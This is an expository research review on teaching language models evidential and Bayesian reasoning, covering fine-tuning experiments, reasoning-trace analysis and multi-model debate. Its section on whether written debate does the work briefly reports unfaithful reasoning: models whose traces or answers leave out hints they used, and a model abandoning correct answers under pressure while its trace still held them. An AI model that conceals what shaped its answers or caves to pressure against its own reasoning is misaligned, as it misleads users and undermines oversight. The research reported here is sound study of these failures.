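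Ordinary models learned little from the traveller's choices. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. It did no better with 30 rounds or with instructions to think step by step, and its base version scored 36%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option. Human volunteers improved from 39% to 47%.

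Qiu and colleagues then trained three models on 6,240 recorded conversations. In one version, the assistant in the recordings always recommended the flight the traveller went on to choose. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The models only learned to reproduce the recommendations, so this was not interactive training. The table gives their accuracy after five rounds on flights and on two tasks they had not trained on.

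| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
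| | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The hotel task resembles the flight task, since each hotel also has four features. The shopping task differs more because it uses descriptions of real products, and a shopper may want something as specific as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Training on flights still helped with shopping, which matters because nobody could easily write an ideal reasoner for that task. But models trained directly on shopping did better. All three tasks also involve working out a person's tastes from their choices, so the results don't show that the same models would weigh witness statements well.

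Models learn more from Bayesian guesses, even when those guesses are wrong, than from correct answers. Early in a conversation, the assistant has seen very little about what the traveller wants, so a model trained on the correct answer has to predict something it cannot know. The Bayesian guess depends only on what the model has also seen. In principle, a model could learn the same thing from correct answers, because among all travellers with the same history, the share who choose each flight is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give it. But the model would have to average over many examples. The need for more examples may not fully explain the difference, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added them.

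They also tested the models on the choices of 500 real people. Bayesian teaching again beat training on correct answers, but it clearly beat no training in only some model families. The untrained models did well from the start because many people want cheap flights, but they did not improve as they saw more choices. People chose inconsistently, and the trained models handled this better than the Bayesian Assistant itself, probably because the Assistant treats every choice as an accurate sign of what the person prefers.

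### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model could learn to recommend the right flights without forming any belief about the traveller. To check, Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5 and worked out which flight those ratings implied. After Bayesian teaching, the ratings from Gemma and Llama implied the right flight 72% of the time. Qwen's ratings did so only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing, even though 68% of its recommendations were right. Either Qwen had learned to choose flights without a usable belief about the traveller, or it had one and the rating question didn't elicit it.

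A model can also fail to use correct conclusions. When the researchers gave untrained Gemma the ideal reasoner's conclusions about the traveller in words, it still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. Similarly, in the film-rating task in *BayesBench*, larger models were better than smaller ones at identifying the viewer but worse at predicting the viewer's ratings.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) analyzed the trained Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained to imitate Bayesian guesses agreed with the ideal reasoner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained to imitate correct answers. Shuffling the order of the evidence, which should not matter under Bayes' rule, did not significantly change either model's agreement. When the Bayesian-taught model made a mistake, it gave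 an average probability of 52% to the ideal reasoner's second choice and only 17% to its last.

The researchers then tried to change the models' beliefs directly. They recorded the internal activity typical of conversations with travellers who had a particular preference, such as for short flights, and blended it into the model's activity in other conversations. If a model bases its recommendation on its belief, the recommendation should change exactly when the ideal reasoner's would. The Bayesian-taught model's recommendations did this 77% of the time, averaged over cases that called for a change and cases that did not. The figure for the model trained on correct answers was 52%, about chance level.

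The model trained on correct answers did have useful beliefs, however, but it did not make full use of them. Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded each model's beliefs from its internal activity and fed them into the ideal reasoner's formula for choosing a flight. This raised that model's agreement with the ideal reasoner from 69% to 78%. The Bayesian-taught model's agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, which suggests that it already uses its beliefs about as well as possible and that its remaining errors come mainly from imperfect beliefs. These measurements cover only flights, so they do not show whether the hotel and shopping gains came about in the same way.

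### Rewarding beliefs and rewarding decisions

Bayesian teaching trains a model's choices directly and its beliefs only indirectly. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward choices and beliefs separately. Suppose a forecaster must decide whether to warn of hail, and the penalty is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a missed storm. If the probability of hail is p, the average penalty is 3(1 − p) for warning and 7p for staying silent, so she should warn whenever p is above 30%. At 40% she should warn even though hail is unlikely. A model can fail at this task by misjudging the probability, or by judging it correctly and still not warning.

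They trained Qwen3 8B on three tasks with known probabilities. One used tables of past cases, one used weather descriptions based on an expert model of hailstorms, and one used clinical notes about simulated patients. The reward for beliefs was

$$r=1-(\hat p-p^*)^2$$

where p̂ is the probability the model states and p* is the correct one. The reward for decisions was 1 minus the avoidable cost of the model's choice, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

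Rewarding beliefs made the stated probabilities more accurate on every task, but decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Rewarding decisions improved them but barely improved beliefs. Much of that benefit disappeared when the model had to state a probability before it chose, so Sun and colleagues suspect it had learned a shortcut from evidence to action. Rewarding beliefs on half the examples and decisions on the other half improved both skills, whether the model answered in one conversation or two. Training the model to state a belief and then act on it worked well in that format, but less well when the stated belief was no longer in the model's context.

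The gains carried over to costs that had not appeared in training. On the clinical task, the gains in decisions also carried over when the model had a third option, to defer. But the researchers trained a separate version of the model for each task and did not determine how far practice in one domain helps in another. They replicated the main pattern with Llama 3.1 8B.

This reward for beliefs requires the correct probability, which the researchers knew only because they had built or chosen artificial tasks. Real questions supply an outcome at best: it hails or it doesn't. A similar score still works. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the average score is

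$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(\hat p-y)^2\right]=1-p^*(1-p^*)-(\hat p-p^*)^2$$

The term p*(1 − p*) does not depend on the model's answer, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the correct probability. If hail is 40% likely, a model receives an average reward of 0.76 for saying 40% and 0.40 for saying 100%. The usual reward for a correct final answer does not depend on confidence. Feedback can therefore train a model's confidence as well as its answers, if someone eventually learns what happened. This condition holds for weather and many diagnoses, but for few disputes about history and hardly any about ethics.

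Some current models do well on the simpler versions of these tasks without special training. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on made no errors that lost points on tables with one feature or none. On tables with five features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost points, mostly through inaccurate probabilities. Part of this loss may come from reasonable disagreement about the task, because it was unclear from the tables whether each feature mattered separately or only the number of features present. The errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored answers under the other assumption.

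### Practice on thousands of invented situations

Practising a skill on varied material is one way to make it general. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model invent nearly 15,000 situations about sport, healthcare and general topics. In a typical one, a few athletes play some matches and the question is how strong one of them is. A language model then wrote a probabilistic program for each situation to specify how hidden quantities such as strength produce visible results such as wins. Running the program backwards from the results gives a probability for each possible answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

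Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B learned to reproduce these whole distributions without reward or interaction. After training, Llama's estimates were closer to the programs' on new kinds of situation. Its answers about sport also matched human judgments better, with the share of variation explained rising from 51% to 78%.

The gains in calibration generalized much further. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 11. On TruthfulQA it fell from 46 points to 28. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 60.0% to 61.2% on MMLU and from 42.2% to 43.2% on TruthfulQA. When a version learned only the average answer to each question, its calibration improved less, to a gap of 22 points on MMLU. As in the flight experiment, models learned more from targets that included the uncertainty.

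But the training barely transferred to the flight task itself. Llama's accuracy there rose from 37.8% to 39.3%, whereas Bayesian teaching on flights had brought the same kind of model to 75%. The average penalty for giving low probability to the right flight fell from 2.91 to 1.25, but a model that gave each flight one chance in three would have a penalty of 1.10. Llama had mostly learned to be less confident when it was guessing. That is part of sound evidential reasoning, but a model can do it and still be unable to learn anything from the evidence.

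The training targets are also only as accurate as the programs that generate them. A language model set the programs' assumptions, such as how often a strong athlete loses to a weak one, and a reasonable person might choose differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched the programs' answers less closely than untrained Llama's did, which Zhang and colleagues find surprising. Gemini may have reasoned badly or made different assumptions about the situations.

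### Rewarding answers found by search

In all these experiments the model is given the evidence, but in reinforcement learning with a search engine it has to find the evidence itself. In Search-R1, which Bowen Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model reasons, sends a query, reads passages from Wikipedia, and repeats these steps until it answers. It earns a reward when its answer matches the reference answer. This training is interactive because each query determines what the model reads next, but nobody argues with the model.

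This reward, like others for correct answers, encourages good use of sources only when using them well changes the answer, so a model that already remembers the answer gets the full reward whatever it retrieves. Retrieving only from Wikipedia also gives the model little practice in judging sources, because every passage comes from the same fairly reliable site.

Later systems trained on messier evidence. ZeroSearch (2025) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote both useful and unhelpful documents, and lowered the documents' quality as training went on. DeepResearcher (2025) trained a model on the live web and reported that it began to check facts against several sources. That is encouraging, but both systems still rewarded the final answer. If unreliable pages often lead to wrong answers, this kind of training should teach a model to discount them. It has no direct way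 to teach a model to count four reprints of a press release as one report, unless counting them separately regularly leads to wrong answers.

### Training on one's own texts

An early experiment used almost no outside feedback. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, proposed the "rationality hypothesis", which holds that suitably designed and trained language models may show advanced rational skills. They tested it with small models trained only on an artificial language, in which every sentence says that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. Each model's training texts were written by fifteen simulated authors, who were each consistent but disagreed with one another about some of the order.

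Pretraining on consistent authors did not produce consistent models. Some failed more than 15% of transitivity checks. A model failed a check if its confidence that a comes before c was lower than the product of its confidences that a comes before b and that b comes before c. Suppose three authors give the orders abc, bca and cab. Two put a before b, and two put b before c, but only one puts a before c. A model that copies these proportions has confidences of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and it fails because 1/3 is less than 2/3 × 2/3, which is 4/9.

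That failure is not necessarily irrational. Someone who thought each author equally likely to be right would hold exactly those three confidences without breaking any rule of probability, and Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the check is not such a rule. But the models also broke actual rules of probability. For example, their confidence in a statement depended on the order in which they had read two others.

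Each model then trained on its own writing for 300 steps. At each step it wrote texts starting from statements it rated very likely, then trained on the sentences in those texts that it rated most likely, mixed with some original material. This is roughly what a person does when she works out the consequences of her opinions and adopts them. Both kinds of violation became less common.

Next, the researchers introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that worked the sentence into their own texts and kept training on those texts came to believe it fully, and their other beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Models trained on the sentence alone, or on the sentence and a record of their previous beliefs, also accepted it, but their other beliefs became badly inconsistent.

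So a model can update its related beliefs on new evidence without a partner, at least in a very simple language. But the experiment treated the new sentence as certain, so the models never had to judge how reliable it was. Self-training also favours self-consistency, so a model that starts from a false belief can write out its consequences and end up more consistently wrong. An opponent might catch this kind of error.

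### How much training a larger model needs

These experiments mostly used small models and leave open how much size contributes. On the flight task, larger models did better even without training. After five rounds, Llama 3 scored 38% with 8 billion parameters and 58% with 70 billion, and Qwen 2.5 scored 37% with 7 billion and 49% with 32 billion. But training on 6,240 examples of Bayesian guesses raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score to 75%, well above the 70-billion-parameter version without that training.

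Size may matter more for how much training a model needs. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model known for its long reasoning, helped a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reason better. Smaller versions improved little, if at all, even though they became better at predicting traces they had not seen. They had apparently learned the style of such reasoning but not how to do it.

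A larger model's advantage could also have come from having more parameters to adjust. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* tests this by severely restricting the changes training can make. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table of numbers in the model, its method learns one number for each row and one for each column, 10,000 in all, instead of 25 million. With 0.03% as many adjustable parameters, the 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially. The more likely explanation is that pretraining had already given it most of what it needed.

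On this reading, scale and training work together, because large-scale pretraining builds abilities that a small amount of the right training can bring out. Smaller models can learn too: models with 7 to 9 billion parameters learned to update their beliefs in a flight task from thousands of examples, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned to choose better tests by training on a larger model's number games. Smaller models seem to need more examples, but this comparison spans different tasks and methods. The 29 traces covered mathematics and logic, where a model does not have to decide how far to trust a source.

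Reasoning traces also complicate the claim that no opponent is needed. DeepSeek-R1 learned largely through reinforcement learning with checked answers, but a long trace may contain objections and replies. If it does, a model that imitates it is learning partly from argument.

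## Signs of debate inside a single model's reasoning

Reasoning models learn to write a long trace before they answer, and these traces contain objections and replies. A model may propose a step, write "Wait, that can't be right" and try something else. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compare this to a conversation among people with different views. They argue that such conversations help explain why reasoning models do better than other models, and they cite Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory in support. If they are right, a model could get some of the benefits of debate without a debate partner.

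### What the traces contain

Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. Two of the models were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and QwQ-32B (32 billion). Their counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 32B, came from the same base models but had been trained to follow instructions, not to reason at length. The other two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers told every model to write out its reasoning, so the four non-reasoning models also produced traces.

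Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four conversational behaviours in each trace. The table gives how much more likely each reasoning model was than its counterpart to show a behaviour more than once. The comparison uses traces for the same problem and adjusts for length, since a behaviour is more likely to recur in a longer trace.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +35 points | +46 points |
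| Shifting to another view or approach | +21 points | +38 points |
| Conflict between views | No increase listed | +29 points |
| Reconciling views | +19 points | +34 points |

The ordinary models showed little conversational behaviour in their traces at any size from 8 to 671 billion parameters, so size alone did not produce it. All of them had been through post-training, so the comparison does not cover base models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more conversational exchanges on harder problems.

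In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 first treated a molecule as related to benzene, then contradicted this, writing that the molecule was not benzene, and rechecked the structure. DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without questioning any step and gave a wrong answer, which it called "a reasonable estimate". Gemini attributed DeepSeek-R1's trace to five voices, including a sceptical checker and an expert who recalled similar reactions.

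Whether these are really voices depends on how the labels are defined. A human rater agreed fairly well with Gemini's counts, most closely on conflict and least on questions and answers, but this shows only that the two applied the definitions similarly. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict between perspectives under these definitions, though a person checking her own sums might write the same words. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found similar habits in smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and described them as backtracking and expressing uncertainty, without mentioning conversation.

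Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could tell voices apart by giving it 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini estimated the number of speakers well, and with two speakers it assigned 82% of the words to the right one. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test cannot show how often Gemini would find several voices in one person's reasoning.

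In Mercier's theory, disagreement is what makes discussion useful, so it also matters that no increase in conflict is listed for DeepSeek-R1. The model did score 16 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on a broader category of negative reactions, but that category combines disagreement with signs of tension such as expressing uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much these habits contribute to accuracy. They estimate the reasoning models' advantage at 26 percentage points and attribute about 8 of them to social behaviour. But the published components add up to only 14 points, and the paper does not explain the gap. Even if the components added up to 26, they could not show that the habits caused the right answers, because the same training may have produced both.

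### Strengthening one feature

An experiment that changes the habit directly gives better evidence of cause. As a model produces each token, it computes long lists of numbers, which make up its internal activity. Researchers can train a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, to break this activity into thousands of simpler patterns, or features. They work out what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it. In activation steering, they add a feature's pattern to the model's activity while it writes, or subtract it, without changing the model's parameters:

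$$h'_t=h_t+s\,d$$

Here h is the model's activity at token t, d is the feature's pattern and s is the strength of the push. A negative s weakens the feature.

Kim and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. From 32,768 features, they chose one that is active on words expressing surprise or realization, such as "Oh!". About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of the other features. They tested the model on 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

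Without steering, the model solved 27.1% of the problems. Strengthening the feature raised this to 54.8%, and weakening the feature lowered it to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also made the model show all four conversational behaviours, check its results and return to earlier steps more often. Steering even more strongly in either direction reduced accuracy.

In one published example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short paragraph and gave an expression containing 2.5 and 1.5, which were not among the numbers it was given. With the feature strengthened, it tried and rejected many combinations before it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

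The steered trace is also many times longer. Kim and colleagues adjust for length when they compare behaviours, but not when they report the doubling from 27.1% to 54.8%. A Countdown player who keeps trying combinations and checking each one will often succeed, so part of the gain may come from more attempts, whether or not the trace resembles a conversation. Letting the unsteered model try again until it had written as much would help to separate the two explanations.

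To check whether steering any feature would have worked, the researchers steered the model with 300 other conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, all chosen at random, testing each on 16 problems. Accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher with the conversational features. This supports some role for conversation, but the difference is small compared with the 28-point gain from the surprise feature, even though the two figures have different baselines. The comparison is also not quite even, because the conversational features had to be ones that tend to appear near the start of a sentence, and the researchers describe no such requirement for the others. Steering at the start of a sentence may be more likely to change the direction of the reasoning, whatever the feature represents.

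Weakening the feature reduced all four conversational behaviours but lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. If the model's ordinary success on these problems depended heavily on conversation, accuracy should have fallen more.

The LessWrong essay *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* praises the study but points out that some unknown process inside the model could produce both the dialogue and the better reasoning. Steering would then improve both even if the dialogue contributed nothing to the reasoning.

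### Rewarding right answers

In the next experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small base model, on Countdown by reinforcement learning. Correct answers accounted for 90% of the reward and correct formatting for the other 10%. The model received no reward for asking itself questions or disagreeing with itself. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its traces became more conversational.

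Questions with answers increased first, followed by conflicts and shifts of view. Shifts of view became less common after about step 160, when the model could reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased at all. This makes sense for Countdown, where an expression either equals the target or doesn't, so a player has nothing to gain by combining two failed attempts. But the resident with one clean water test and one bad one has to combine them into a single judgment, and Countdown gives a model no practice at that.

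A trace from step 120 illustrates the two voices that Gemini found in the trained model. The model had to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. One voice tries combinations, while the other comments that none of them has worked and eventually suggests that the puzzle may be impossible. The puzzle does have a solution, 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14. The second voice never finds a flaw in the first one's method or suggests a better one, so it comments on the attempts more than it argues against them. This is only one trace, from about halfway through training, but Kim and colleagues chose it to show the voices emerging.

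### Dialogues against monologues

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversational form speeds up learning by giving some models examples to imitate before reinforcement learning. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote dialogues in which two to four characters solve a Countdown problem together, as well as single-voice solutions to the same problems. Each set had 600 examples with correct final answers, including 100 used for validation.

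| Model and training step | Tuned on dialogues first | Tuned on monologues first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* reports that the Qwen model that had seen no examples was at only 6% at step 40. Both it and the monologue-tuned model later caught up almost completely with the dialogue-tuned one. The dialogues therefore saved Qwen training time but gave it no ability that the other models failed to reach. Llama's results are more favourable to dialogue, because the gap was still wide at step 150 and the monologue-tuned model had stopped improving. Kim and colleagues are inconsistent about the end of training, writing in the text that dialogue leads to higher final accuracy but in a caption that the two kinds of tuned model eventually converge.

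The larger model wrote both the dialogues and the monologues, so its help cannot explain why the dialogues did better, though it can explain part of the lead both had over the untuned model, which had no such help.

A bigger problem is that the dialogues and monologues differ in content. In the sample dialogue, the characters reach 20 when they need 32, notice the mistake and recalculate. The sample monologue goes straight to the solution and verifies it. If these samples are typical, the dialogues taught the models how to recover from a failed attempt and the monologues mostly did not. A third set of examples, in which a single voice makes and corrects the same mistakes, would show whether the number of voices matters.

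Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a different subject. They tuned models on Countdown dialogues, this time written by GPT-4.1, and then used reinforcement learning to train them to judge 23,299 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. These models improved faster early in training than models that had not seen the dialogues. This result is the closest to evidential reasoning, but no group was tuned on monologues, so worked examples of any kind might have helped as much. The task as described also supplies only a claim, without documents for or against it. A model can therefore do well without weighing evidence, either by remembering the facts or by learning what false claims tend to sound like.

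### Whether the model needs a partner

These experiments give some support to the idea that a debate-like structure helps. The habits became more common even though the reward did not depend on them, and models that began with dialogues learned faster. But Gemini counted how many times each behaviour appeared in a trace, so if traces grew longer during training, that could explain part of the increase even if the style stayed the same.

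The same results are some evidence against the claim that models must argue with others. The Qwen model developed conversational habits when an automatic check rewarded it for correct answers, though nobody replied to it or challenged its answers. This fits the view that checkable feedback is enough, at least for a game in which every answer is easy to check.

Reinforcement learning probably built these habits from something the model had already learned. The researchers found the surprise feature with a sparse autoencoder trained on general web text and identified it from passages of ordinary conversation. Pretraining on recorded arguments may have supplied the form, and rewards for correct answers may have taught the model when to use it.

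No independent team seems to have published a replication of the steering or tuning experiments. Both used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and relied mainly on one arithmetic game.

### Do these habits go with right answers?

A later study of other models, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), also found that reasoning models correct themselves more, but it raises doubts about how much this helps. It analysed 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including some that could interpret images. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. The reasoning models also considered alternatives and expressed doubt much more often.

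Nyandwi and colleagues then compared accuracy in traces with and without each habit. For the text-only models, traces with self-correction were right 12 percentage points more often, traces that considered alternatives were about as accurate as those that didn't, and traces that expressed doubt were right 14 points less often. Hard questions could explain some of this, because they cause both doubt and mistakes. To account for difficulty, the researchers had one small model, Qwen3 4B, attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. In the model's reasoning version, expressing doubt made no difference, but attempts with self-correction were right 27 points more often, which suggests that self-correction is useful in mathematics.

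Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was one of the best signs of a right answer. Traces with this quality were right 99.6% of the time, and those without it 20%. The gap is probably inflated, because GPT-4o could see the correct answers when it labelled the traces, and a judge who knows that an answer is wrong is more likely to call a confident trace overconfident. Still, reasoning models did not show this quality more often than the other models, and they did not ground their claims in the question's evidence much more often. These two habits are closer to sound evidential reasoning than saying "wait" is, and the training that made traces more argumentative did little to increase either.

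The benefit of self-correction also depended on the task. When a trace contained a detectable failure, reasoning models still reached the right answer 41% of the time on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 18% for the other models. On LogiQA2, which tests logical reasoning, the reasoning models did worse, at 11% compared with 25%. Countdown may therefore be an unusually good setting for self-correction, since a model can use arithmetic to see clearly when an attempt has failed.

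### Whether the written debate does the work

Signs of debate in a reasoning trace matter less if the trace has little to do with how the model reaches its answer. A trace can read like a real debate even if the model had already settled on its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when some of that influence bypasses the trace, however sensible the trace looks.

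One way to test whether a reasoning trace reflects the model's underlying computation is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that if the answer barely changes, the trace is weak evidence about that computation. Steering doesn't isolate the trace's effect because it alters the model's internal activity and its text together. A better test of a society of thought would delete or reverse the winning objection in a trace and then let the model finish.

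Tests on other models give mixed results. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that reasoning steps with no causal effect on the answer depend more on the model's family than on the problem's difficulty. A finding about DeepSeek-R1's traces may therefore not apply to another company's model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared the internal features a model uses when it answers directly with those it uses when it reasons aloud. The features common to both accounted for nearly all the measured effect on reasoning aloud, and those active only during reasoning aloud added nothing. This is evidence against the idea that writing a trace activates a separate set of reasoners. The trace can still be useful, because a model can apply the same features many times over a long trace and build on its earlier results.

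Traces can also leave out what influenced an answer, though they can reveal far more than the answer itself does. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge using hints placed in their questions, and rated DeepSeek-R1 faithful in 74.8% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its final answers.

A model may reach the right conclusion in its trace and then give a different answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), researchers pressured Qwen3 32B to abandon correct answers. When it first gave in, its trace still held the right answer about half the time on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 55% of the time on short-answer questions. The figure was 32% on grade-school arithmetic, which the researchers attribute to the answer being the last step of the calculation. Because arithmetic ties the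 trace to the answer unusually closely, results from Countdown, which is also arithmetic, may overstate how much a written debate would influence the answer to a question about evidence.

Even a trace that determines the answer may contain bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test the validity of traces directly, because no program can mechanically check reasoning written in ordinary language. Rewards for correct answers don't test validity either.

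*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) comes closest to testing whether reasoning aloud improves the use of evidence. The study tested Qwen3 32B and three Claude 4.5 models on sources of varying quality, with reasoning mode on and off. In both modes, all four models responded to whether a source described its methods in a convincing style, but trusted sources with spurious numbers about as much as sources with plausible ones. Suppose the resident receives a polished report in which 40 wells were tested and 55 of them contained solvent. A model with the same weakness could raise several objections to the report and answer them all without noticing that the numbers are impossible.

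## Experiments in which models argue with one another

A model that criticizes its own reasoning may repeat the mistake it is trying to find. Other models might catch it, and researchers have tried this in two ways. Some have models discuss questions while answering them, and others train models on such discussions. In both cases, a fair comparison gives a model working alone the same number of attempts.

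### Debate without training

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After one or more rounds, the most common answer becomes the final answer. The procedure is closer to a discussion than to a formal debate, because the copies are not assigned sides and are prompted to treat the other answers as advice. Du and colleagues found that this procedure was more accurate than a single copy on mathematics and factual questions.

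A simpler method is to ask the model the same question several times and take a vote. Suppose a model gets yes-or-no questions right 60% of the time and its errors are independent. A vote over three answers is right 65% of the time, and a vote over nine 73%. Three copies that answer once and revise twice also produce nine answers, so a debate that raised accuracy from 60% to 70% would do worse than voting. It would also use more computation, because the copies have to read each other's work. Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues made this comparison in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that debate did no better than a vote over the same number of answers.

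*Debate or Vote* (2025), by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, offers a mathematical explanation, which *Learning from Self-Debate* extends. Each copy's belief can be compared to an urn of ten tickets, six of which carry the right answer. The copy answers by drawing a ticket at random. After each round, it adds one ticket for each of the five answers it has seen, including its own. If all the copies are right 60% of the time, three of the five new tickets will be right on average, so the urn will hold nine right tickets out of 15, which is still 60%. The share of right tickets may rise in one urn and fall in another, but the average stays the same. A final vote improves on this, but the copies could have held that vote before the debate.

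Discussion helps in this model only if the copies also judge what they read. Suppose each copy adds five more tickets according to its own criticism of the arguments, and four of them are right, where its current belief would have put three. The average share of right tickets rises to 13 out of 20, or 65%. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t]=p_{t-1}+\frac{\delta}{S+C}$$

where p is the share of right tickets, S is the number of tickets before the round, C is the number added, and δ is the number of extra right tickets that come from good criticism. In the example, δ is 1, S is 10 and C is 10. The next round adds only 1/30, or about 3 percentage points, because the urn is fuller. The copies' answers also become more alike as they read the same texts, so a vote among them is worth less. This would explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse. But the formula takes good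 criticism as given, and good criticism is largely the skill that debate is supposed to supply.

Results from 2026 suggest that debate can still make current models less accurate. *Learning from Self-Debate* tested Qwen3 4B on four sets of mathematics problems after ordinary reinforcement learning with checked answers. A vote over five separate answers was right 52.8% of the time on average, while three copies that debated for one round, producing six answers in total, were right 50.5% of the time. On the easiest set, a debate among five copies reduced accuracy from 86.9% in their initial vote to 83.1%.

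Debate may work better between different models. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues argued in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) that common debate methods often fail to beat voting, even when they use more computation, but consistently improve when they combine different models.

### A direct test of the argumentative theory

Mercier's theory also predicts that like-minded participants gain little from discussion. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bath, tested the theory on models. In the main experiment, Mistral Large (675 billion parameters), Nemotron Nano 3 and Qwen3 Coder (30 billion each) and Ministral 3 (3 billion) answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In each of four rounds, every model criticized the other three models' answers, and then all four revised their own. To keep critics from being too agreeable,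 the prompt told them to point out errors and did not ask whether they agreed.

Pecher then removed one ingredient at a time.

| Condition | What changed | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate | Nothing | They moved closer together and the group improved |
| Sham criticism | Critics made irrelevant comments | The larger models barely changed and the smaller ones got worse |
| Working alone | Each model revised its answers without critics | They stayed almost constant |
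| No revision | Models had to keep their answers | They stayed almost constant, except that Nemotron improved |
| Identical models | Four copies of one model answered 50 questions | They did not improve at any of three sizes |

The argumentative theory predicts this pattern, but copying could produce much of it. In the urn model, a participant that is right 40% of the time will improve if it adds the answers of others who are right 80% of the time, even if it ignores their reasons. The sham criticism shows that irrelevant text doesn't have the same effect, but the arguments still may not have mattered, because real criticism also reveals which answer the critic prefers. A condition in which models saw each other's answers without reasons would have helped settle this. Pecher also did not compare the debates with a vote among the four models.

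The largest gains came in a further experiment, in which Pecher had eight fixed critics comment on one model at a time. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters rose from 51% to 78% after three rounds, while the 27-billion-parameter version rose only from 72% to 74%. Several of the critics were far larger than the small Gemma model, so here too it may simply have copied their answers.

Pecher also read the debates on ten randomly chosen questions and counted how often each model argued for the right answer. Pecher reports 18 more correct arguments in debate than when the models worked alone, but the listed differences add up to 16. Two of those 16 come from the initial answers, before any debate. Mistral Large, the biggest model, argued for the right answer less often in debate than alone.

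When a critic had supported the right answer, the model's next answer was right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% when the critic had not. The critic's support may not have caused all of this difference, because an easy question makes both the critic and the model more likely to be right. The figures also include models that already had the right answer and kept it.

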